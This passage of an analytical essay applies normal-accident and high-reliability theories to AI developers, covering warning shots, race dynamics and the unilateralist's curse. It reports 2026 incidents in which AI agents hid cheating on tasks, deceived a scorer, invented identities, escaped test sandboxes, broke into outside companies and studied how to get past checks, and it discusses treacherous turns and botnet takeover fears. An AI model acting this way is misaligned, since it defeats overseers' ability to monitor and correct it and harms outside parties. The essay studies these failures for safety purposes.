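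Karl Weick, who worked with the group, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later reduced such findings to five habits: watching for weak signals of trouble, distrusting simple explanations, staying close to daily operations, preparing to recover from failure, and deferring to expertise. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises these habits.

There is little evidence that these habits make organisations safer. The researchers studied only organisations they already believed to be highly reliable, so they could not tell whether less safe ones had the same habits. They knew this, and according to Bourrier they never meant to test a large sample or advise managers. Rochlin preferred the label "reliability-seeking" to "high reliability", which he thought implied an absolute standard, but many companies now want the original label for their public image.

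### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories by examining the American military's record with nuclear weapons. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, because no weapon had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The high-reliability theory implied that backups had caught failures and that commanders had corrected their mistakes after near misses, while Perrow's implied that backups had created new dangers and that nobody had learned from close calls.

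Some of the backups in the record were themselves dangerous. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber, which was carrying hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the ice a few miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in its bombs went off. A crash on the base itself could have been mistaken for an attack on the radar.

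Near misses did not always lead to lasting corrections. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, radar operators mistook test data for a missile launched from Cuba. In 1979, a training tape caused a similar false warning, this time of a large Soviet attack.

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the US nuclear arsenal safe. In his 1995 summary, *Limits of safety*, he attributed this to hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling, and the narrow interests of people inside these organisations, which limit how much the organisations learn from accidents.

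La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the theories were not rivals and that his group's research could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and accused the Berkeley researchers of getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. The charge is partly fair, since the researchers depended on those organisations for access. But Perrow and Sagan worked mostly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which show little of how people prevent accidents on an ordinary day.

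### Why the record does not settle the argument

Leveson and colleagues point out that readers can take Sagan's near misses as proof of either luck or strong defences. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence. The intruder was a bear, but a faulty alarm at another base sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. A follower of Perrow would say that only one officer's quick thinking prevented a disaster, while a high-reliability researcher would say that the officer did what good staff are expected to do.

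Perrow's theory is also hard to refute because it sets no deadline for an accident. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 1% a year, there would still be about a 45% chance of going 80 years without one (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Perrow admitted that he might have judged how complex and tightly coupled some systems were partly from how often they failed. To the extent that he did, their accident records could not count as evidence for the theory.

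Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe an attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile high reliability theory with normal accident theory. On their account, good habits keep an organisation safe for a while, but daily practice slowly drifts away from written procedure. Then an emergency requires close coordination that the staff can no longer manage, and a normal accident follows. This is plausible, but it lets supporters of high reliability theory explain any accident by saying that the organisation had already stopped being highly reliable. Perrow rejected the reconciliation because, according to a rejoinder to him, *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), he believed that normal accidents are inevitable whatever practices an organisation follows.

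A fairer test would first rate organisations on their designs and habits, and then count near misses in all of them. Researchers would struggle to do this with nuclear commands, which are few and secretive. It may be feasible for AI developers, which log millions of agent runs and could compare how often agents cross a boundary under different arrangements.

### Applying the theories to AI

Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Their workings are opaque, they can act too fast for people to stop them, and their operators have goals besides safety. He made an exception for systems whose output passes through slower human institutions, such as courts, because people there have time to notice errors.

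Maas was right about complexity. In 2026, OpenAI's test agents used a store meant to supply them with software to exchange messages and reach the internet. He was less clearly right about coupling during training and testing. A paused model does nothing further unless it has left programs running elsewhere, whereas a nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down. An agent may also search for small failures, while the accidents Perrow described need such failures to coincide by chance.

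Williams and Yampolskiy warn that tools that explain an AI system's behaviour can mislead their users. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings and confused the operators. They argue that an AI system that only reports a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation. Developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning face the same problem if that reasoning does not reflect what the model is doing.

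Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's idea to the companies themselves. They name four causes of drift: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational divisions that keep safety information from people who could act on it, and weak independent oversight. On oversight, they compare AI developers with Boeing, whose employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX for the American regulator. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The comparison is now somewhat less apt because OpenAI and Anthropic have let in outside evaluators, though on terms the companies set.

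The paper concedes that its evidence, such as the departures of safety researchers, also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. It proposes distinguishing learning from drift by what prompts a company to change its safety policy. A company that is learning would be expected to revise its policy in response to new safety information, while one that is drifting would be expected to loosen it in response to competitors.

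By that test, OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases and Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause look like drift, because both were responses to competitors. OpenAI's disclosure rules and safety-case guidelines, which followed the July intrusion, look like learning. There are too few published revisions to decide between the two explanations, and both may be true of the same company at different times.

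Other writers want AI developers to borrow from highly reliable organisations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likens its proposed research standards to the habits Weick and Sutcliffe describe, and would add public audits and outside criticism. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a part that a company can install, because culture affects which safety measures staff consider legitimate. For example, an off-switch is of little use if staff expect to be punished for a false alarm.

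### Four conditions for high reliability

Leveson and colleagues argue that the organisations the Berkeley group studied had advantages that most others lack. The table compares these advantages with what AI developers have published or other sources have reported.

| Condition | Organisations in the Berkeley study | AI developers | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, well-understood technology | Only a few major changes to carrier aviation in about 75 years | New models within months of one another, some of which push against limits where earlier ones stopped | No |
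| Learning from near misses | Regular review of daily work | Searches of past runs and some public disclosure, but an OpenAI test continued after an alert in June 2026 | Partly, and improving |
| Agreed priority of safety | Safety was the main purpose or close to it | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause | Partly |
| Spare capacity | Flights could wait, and several people checked one task | Training pauses and costly monitoring, but many tests ran without live monitoring before July 2026 | Partly |

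Developers can't meet the first condition just by trying harder. La Porte and a colleague wrote that people in the organisations they studied "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Even OpenAI's president does not claim this of AI engineers. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, describes a further problem, the "epistemic accident", in which engineers reason well from knowledge that later proves wrong. His example is an airliner whose fuselage failed in flight in 1988. He challenges the assumption that every such failure involves an error somebody could have foreseen. Long experience with one design exposes gaps in engineers' knowledge, but AI developers replace their models before they can gain much experience with them.

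AI developers are better placed to learn from near misses than Maas feared. There were many warnings in 2026, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened from the agents' transcripts. Maas had worried that opaque systems would give few warnings and that people might not recognise a near accident. Barkett and colleagues recommend an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one in American aviation, which would help most with the near misses that companies find embarrassing.

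Safety is harder to put first when it limits an organisation's work than when it is the purpose of that work. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, whereas an AI company exists to build and sell models. Leveson and colleagues note that the Berkeley researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. The carriers would have had other priorities in wartime, and competition puts AI developers in a position closer to that of a carrier at war.

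The pauses of 2026 show that developers have spare capacity when managers choose to use it. Developers could also copy the rule that lets any sailor on an aircraft carrier call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this rule works because the sailor can only move the system towards a safe state, and doing that rarely requires knowledge of the whole operation. Pausing a training run is usually similar, so a developer could let any member of staff order a pause. Withdrawing a model that hospitals rely on could harm people, so that decision needs someone who understands the dangers of both withdrawing the model and keeping it in use.

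## Arguments that developers will or will not anticipate loss of control

A rule that lets any employee pause a training run helps only if employees recognise trouble. In 2019 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed several researchers who were fairly confident that developers would recognise it. One was Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90% chance that AI systems would not wipe out humanity by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry about the long-term future. His main reason, according to *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), was that AI would develop gradually and researchers would correct problems as they appeared.

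The optimistic argument has five premises:

1. Developers would lose a great deal by losing control, so they try to avoid it.
2. AI systems fail in small ways before they fail disastrously.
3. Developers notice the small failures and understand what they mean.
4. The fixes also work on stronger systems.
5. Developers have enough time to make the fixes, and they use it.

If each of the five premises for optimism had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would be true only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But a false premise need not lead to disaster. Paul Christiano, another interviewee, thought the argument for disaster could also fail in several places, which Shah calls "saving throws" in his summary of the interviews. The problem might not exist, it might take only a little effort to solve, or people might agree not to build the dangerous systems. If there were five independent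 ways to avoid disaster, each with a 40% chance of working, at least one would work about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

Neither calculation is reliable, because the chances are not independent. A company in a hurry is more likely to misread a warning, fix it badly and refuse to coordinate with others, so a single cause could make several premises false or several ways of preventing loss of control fail.

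### What developers stand to lose

Shah expected companies to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker expected engineers to develop AI step by step and test it before use, as they do with other technologies. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable through decades of refinement.

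In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that poor safety often hurts the responsible company's business. They cite the self-driving car industry, where Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents while Waymo, which had a better safety record, grew.

However, a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose that skipping a safeguard would earn a company $50 billion but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the safeguard is worth having. But if the company is worth $1 trillion and the disaster would destroy it, its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it would expect to profit from skipping the safeguard. Shah's point about extinction is a partial answer, since the managers would die too, but it doesn't cover disasters they would survive.

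OpenAI's staff knew what the company could lose. In his July talk on sandboxes, the engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned that "you lose trust once and it's very hard to regain", as The Stack reports. The intrusion did OpenAI considerable harm, including delayed training and later a lawsuit, and probably more harm than it did Hugging Face. This supports the first premise, but only for harm that somebody traces to the developer. OpenAI kept the episode on the German wiki private until outsiders found it.

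Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) reports his accusation that both companies privately understand the danger and are "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, agreed about the danger and, in a reply quoted by the Hindustan Times, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, though he considered the risk from current models low.

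Hubinger's reply is good evidence that at least some people inside a leading developer foresee the general danger and continue anyway. Two employees' views can't show what a whole company believes, though, and Coxon's claim about private views is hard to check. For the optimistic argument to hold, the people who foresee the danger must also be able and willing to act on it.

### Warning shots

A warning shot is a limited failure that reveals a danger before a much worse failure occurs. Shah expects warning shots because he expects AI to improve without large jumps, so that a system twice as capable as a person comes before one three times as capable. If a system instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of disaster at about 70%, though he trusted this figure even less than his others.

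The economist Robin Hanson gave reasons not to expect a sudden jump in AI progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he pointed to citations of academic papers and to the performance of locomotives since about 1800. Both suggest that most progress comes from many small advances and a few larger ones. Gradual progress would give people more warning than a single discovery would. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely every year, there is about a 5% chance of it arriving within ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰), perhaps with no warning. If it depends on steady work that takes 200 years, give or take 10%, the chance of it arriving that soon is practically zero, and people will see it coming.

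Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which now looks much too long, but his point about jumps does not depend on the date. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson later estimated a less than 1% chance that a sudden take-off would end the world.

The main objection to the view that developers will anticipate loss of control is the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is too strong to stop. Shah agreed that extinction would almost certainly involve deception. But he strongly expected that people would have caught an earlier system trying to deceive them, since a weaker system is likely to do it badly.

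Events in 2026 supported the second premise, that dangerous systems will show warning signs before they cause serious harm. Agents hid their cheating, invented identities and broke into real companies, and people found out while the damage was still small. But these incidents don't show that every dangerous system would give such a warning. A system patient enough to hide its aims would have caused no incident, so we can't tell from the record whether one exists.

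The same events are also bad news by Christiano's 2019 standard, since he said then that a treacherous turn short of catastrophe would make him more pessimistic. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) adds that he would watch whether AI systems became deceptive and how they responded to simple oversight. The July agents don't fully meet his description because they did not wait until they were strong. But some of them tried to deceive the scorer, and they responded to a possible check by studying how to get past it.

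Developers may also get fewer warnings as systems improve, because a larger share of failures could be catastrophic. If one failure in 100 is catastrophic, developers have about an 82% chance of seeing at least 20 smaller failures first (0.99²⁰). If one in ten is catastrophic, the chance falls to 12% (0.9²⁰). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in July but more capable could cause catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. This is a worry rather than a measurement, but the reasoning is sound, because a repeat of July would be a much larger event if the agents were much better at hacking.

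Good containment can even delay the warning that a system's aims are faulty. If barriers stop every small failure and the aims stay faulty, the first failure to get through may come from a much stronger system. This is another reason to count blocked attempts as incidents and investigate them.

### Whether anyone reads the warning correctly

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event will make people agree that the danger has arrived. He cited a 1960s experiment in which psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students sitting alone, 75% reported the smoke, but someone reported it in only 38% of groups of three. If each student in a group had been as likely to report it as a student alone, about 98% of groups would have done so (1 − 0.25³).

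Yudkowsky argues that people look at one another, see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm gets them to leave because it makes leaving socially acceptable, even though most alarms are false. He expected nothing comparable for AI. Researchers would keep disagreeing about what each new result meant, and anyone who reacted strongly would look foolish.

His essay is about the arrival of human-level AI, but the reasoning also applies to loss of control. The July intrusion is a fair test of that reasoning, and within the industry it did work somewhat like an alarm. Amodei cited it as one of two reasons for developers to slow down, and he urged every company to act as if the incident had happened to it. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him.

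People outside the industry still disagree about whether the agents were uncontrollable or OpenAI was merely careless, so Yudkowsky was right that no incident compels agreement. But the optimists' argument doesn't require everyone to agree, because it is the developer who has to make the fix. OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in May, which suggests that a developer can learn to read warnings after a bad enough failure.

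Shah also expected warnings to become easier to read, because he thought more capable systems would increasingly use human concepts such as objects, causes and deception. Researchers might then find a part of the network that responds when one speaker in a dialogue is trying to deceive another. OpenAI already uses detectors to inspect its models' internal activity. But the company finds its models harder to monitor as they improve, so it is too early to say that Shah was right.

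Hanson worried in 2019 that frequent early warnings would lead the public to regard fear of AI as a false alarm before the problem became acute. Coxon has taken this risk by calling it plausible that things will be out of control by the end of 2027. If they are not, many people will probably take the next warning less seriously, even if the danger has grown.

### A cure or a patch

Shah's biggest disagreement with more pessimistic researchers was about whether AI would develop gradually. He thought they probably also disagreed about how developers respond when they notice a failure, with Shah expecting them to solve the underlying problem and the pessimists expecting them to hide the symptom with a quick fix and put the system back into use. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, also considers this disagreement central and notes that many of the optimists' reasons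 concern how institutions behave, which economists and sociologists may understand better than AI researchers do.

Shah's evidence was the research on unfairness in AI systems, which grew quickly once people noticed the problem. Companies kept using the systems, and he thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. A pessimist could use the same example to argue that developers do not stop while they look for a fix.

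Adam Gleave, who was also optimistic overall, doubted that the field had the habits this premise requires. He thought AI researchers cared too much about impressive results and too little about reliable engineering. He trusted aircraft engineers more because their profession puts reliability first, though even they have accidents with new designs.

On the technical side, researchers disagree about whether trial and error works at all. Christiano thought that cleanly stated algorithmic problems are usually either solvable or provably impossible, so a few years of failure would be little evidence of how hard alignment is. Shah doubted that alignment is such a problem, because nobody can state it without vague terms such as "trying to do something". Researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, expected trial and error to produce solutions that only appear to work.

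The quick fixes of 2026 worked poorly. When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in July, it removed one route but left the impossible tasks and trained persistence that led agents to look for routes. Its stronger measures after the intrusion did not prevent the September breach, although they detected it quickly. Anthropic's repair of its flawed training environments in the spring came closer to fixing the underlying problem because it removed rewards for cheating.

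Developers could test whether a fix is a patch or a cure by training a model against only some known kinds of misbehaviour. Suppose a company knows of 100 kinds and trains its model against 50 of them. If misbehaviour falls by 90% in those 50 and by only 10% in the others, the fix is a patch. Similar falls in both groups would suggest a cure for models of about the same strength. Neither this test nor anything that happened in 2026 can show whether a fix will hold for a far more capable system, so the fourth premise remains untested for such systems.

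Shah's position has become harder to classify. In 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, recorded after he joined Google DeepMind, he said that nobody had very compelling arguments that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe. This is compatible with his earlier 90% estimate, which he had always called a guess, but it gives developers little reason to rely on that estimate.

### Whether there is time

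In 2019 Hanson thought it was too early to put much effort into AI safety. He argued that people would know more later, and that useful work on a technology's dangers usually begins once there are concrete designs to study. He compared early AI safety research to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war.

Whatever its merits then, this argument is now a reason to act, because the designs exist. Amodei similarly thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

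Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to have a lot of time to prepare. They argue that new technology takes decades to spread through an economy, and that organisations will not give a system much power until it has proved reliable in less important work. Both points are reasonable for customers but weaker for developers, who use new models before anyone else does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so slow adoption by customers did not protect against the attack.

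Developers could also run out of time without a sudden jump in capabilities. If a proper fix takes six months and a more capable model appears every three months, two more models will have appeared by the time the fix is ready. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. Outsiders cannot easily check this, but it is one reason the fifth premise looks weaker than it did in 2019.

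Christiano has changed his mind most clearly. He long believed that AI would take off gradually and that people would make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He announced this as he joined the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

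### A model of the race

Developers who have time to take precautions may still fear that using it will let a competitor finish first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

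A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. If e = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the result is worth (1 − e)s to the second team.
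2. The second team could win instead by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it.
3. It prefers to do this if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.
4. The leader therefore keeps its safety down to Δ/e to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can afford full safety.

With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70% if e = 1, 40% if e = 0.5, and zero if e is 0.3 or less. The paper also finds that adding teams can raise the danger, and so can letting teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut safety.

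Shah's view corresponds to a low e. He argued that racing a little faster brings a little more power and a little more risk of extinction, which is a bad trade for every team. He also argued that a slight lead does not win a developer anything final. He would worry more if a small lead brought a decisive advantage, or if some developers did not believe in the danger. The model excludes the second possibility by assuming that teams know exactly how much risk they are taking.

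### What the calls for a slower pace reveal

Public statements from 2026 give some idea of how much developers and governments mind losing control. In "Pacing the Frontier", senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. This is a smaller request than asking for an actual slowdown. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

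In his September essay, Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on other companies and on governments, and Amodei writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This fits the race model, which predicts that a developer would like everyone to slow down but will not slow down much alone.

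Sam Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling pacing a "primary topic" of recent discussions at OpenAI. Elon Musk also agreed, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them would do little about incidents like those in 2026, because nearly all of those happened before release.

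Some readers suspect commercial motives behind developers' warnings. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible share listing and that xAI had just raised $20 billion. A leading company might also like rules that preserve its lead. The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't fully explain the companies' behavior, because Anthropic also delayed training and OpenAI shelved a release, and both decisions had drawbacks for the companies.

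AI companies' retreat from earlier safety promises suggests that they are under strong competitive pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause at dangerous levels of ability. The institute chose reviewers who share its concerns, but anyone can check the finding by comparing the old policies with the new ones. Competition is a more likely cause than the character of any one company, because all four rivals retreated from the same kind of promise.

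Governments appear to mind losing the AI race even more than developers do. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Even developers who trusted one another would find it hard to slow down under governments with these views.

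Amodei (2026) shares part of this concern. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also supports export controls. The two positions are consistent in the race model, where a larger lead lets the leader do more safety work without falling behind. But the leader has to use its lead for safety, and competition among American companies gives each of them a reason not to.

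Amodei hopes that competition can also spread responsible practices. When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well be true of practices that are easy to copy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

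Amodei also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this in time, and he is right that the promise is worth little without one. Evaluators inside the company could help, but thezvi reports that companies are not giving them the full access of an employee because they want to protect trade secrets. SecureWorld cites a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies developers' safety practices, that few of the leading laboratories have published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control.

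### One mistaken developer is enough

Even if every developer were careful and none of them raced, one could still misjudge the danger and go ahead. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement, whether the step is taken depends on the person who most underestimates the danger.

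Suppose that five developers, none of them reckless, each consider building a system that is in fact too dangerous to contain. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging that it can contain the system. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, it would be 65%.

A rule about who may go ahead would change these figures. The table also shows what happens if half of each developer's 10% comes from a mistake that all five share, such as trusting the same faulty test. The last column assumes that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe system.

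| Rule | Dangerous system goes ahead, independent mistakes | Dangerous system goes ahead, half of the mistakes shared | Safe system blocked, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may decide to proceed | 41% | 28% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three of the five must agree | Under 1% | 5% | Under 1% |
| All five must agree | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 41% |

If developers make mistakes independently, a majority rule does well at both stopping dangerous systems and allowing safe ones. Requiring all five developers to approve a system would stop nearly every dangerous one but also two in five safe ones, so developers would be tempted to ignore the rule. No voting rule can correct a mistake that all five developers share. Companies that rely on the same outside evaluators and published tests probably share many mistakes.

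Developers can reduce the unilateralist's curse without a vote by sharing evidence of danger. A developer that is about to go ahead and learns that four competent rivals consider the system uncontainable has good reason to reconsider. In the race model, however, developers cut safety when they learn how close a rival is. Companies could therefore publish failed containment tests and alarming behaviour quickly, but keep quiet about how far their next model has progressed.

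Some governments want someone independent of the competing developers to judge whether a system is safe. The Hindustan Times reports that the leaders of Finland and Norway called in September 2026 for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on selling systems that fail tests of safety and control. Such a veto would reduce the chance that one company's error reaches the public. It would come too late for a system that escapes during training, so it would also need to apply before the riskiest training runs.

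Each company currently decides for itself whether to release a system, so one company's misjudgment can result in a dangerous release. Some policies increase this risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival has already released a similarly dangerous system. One developer's mistake can then lead others to release systems they would otherwise have held back.
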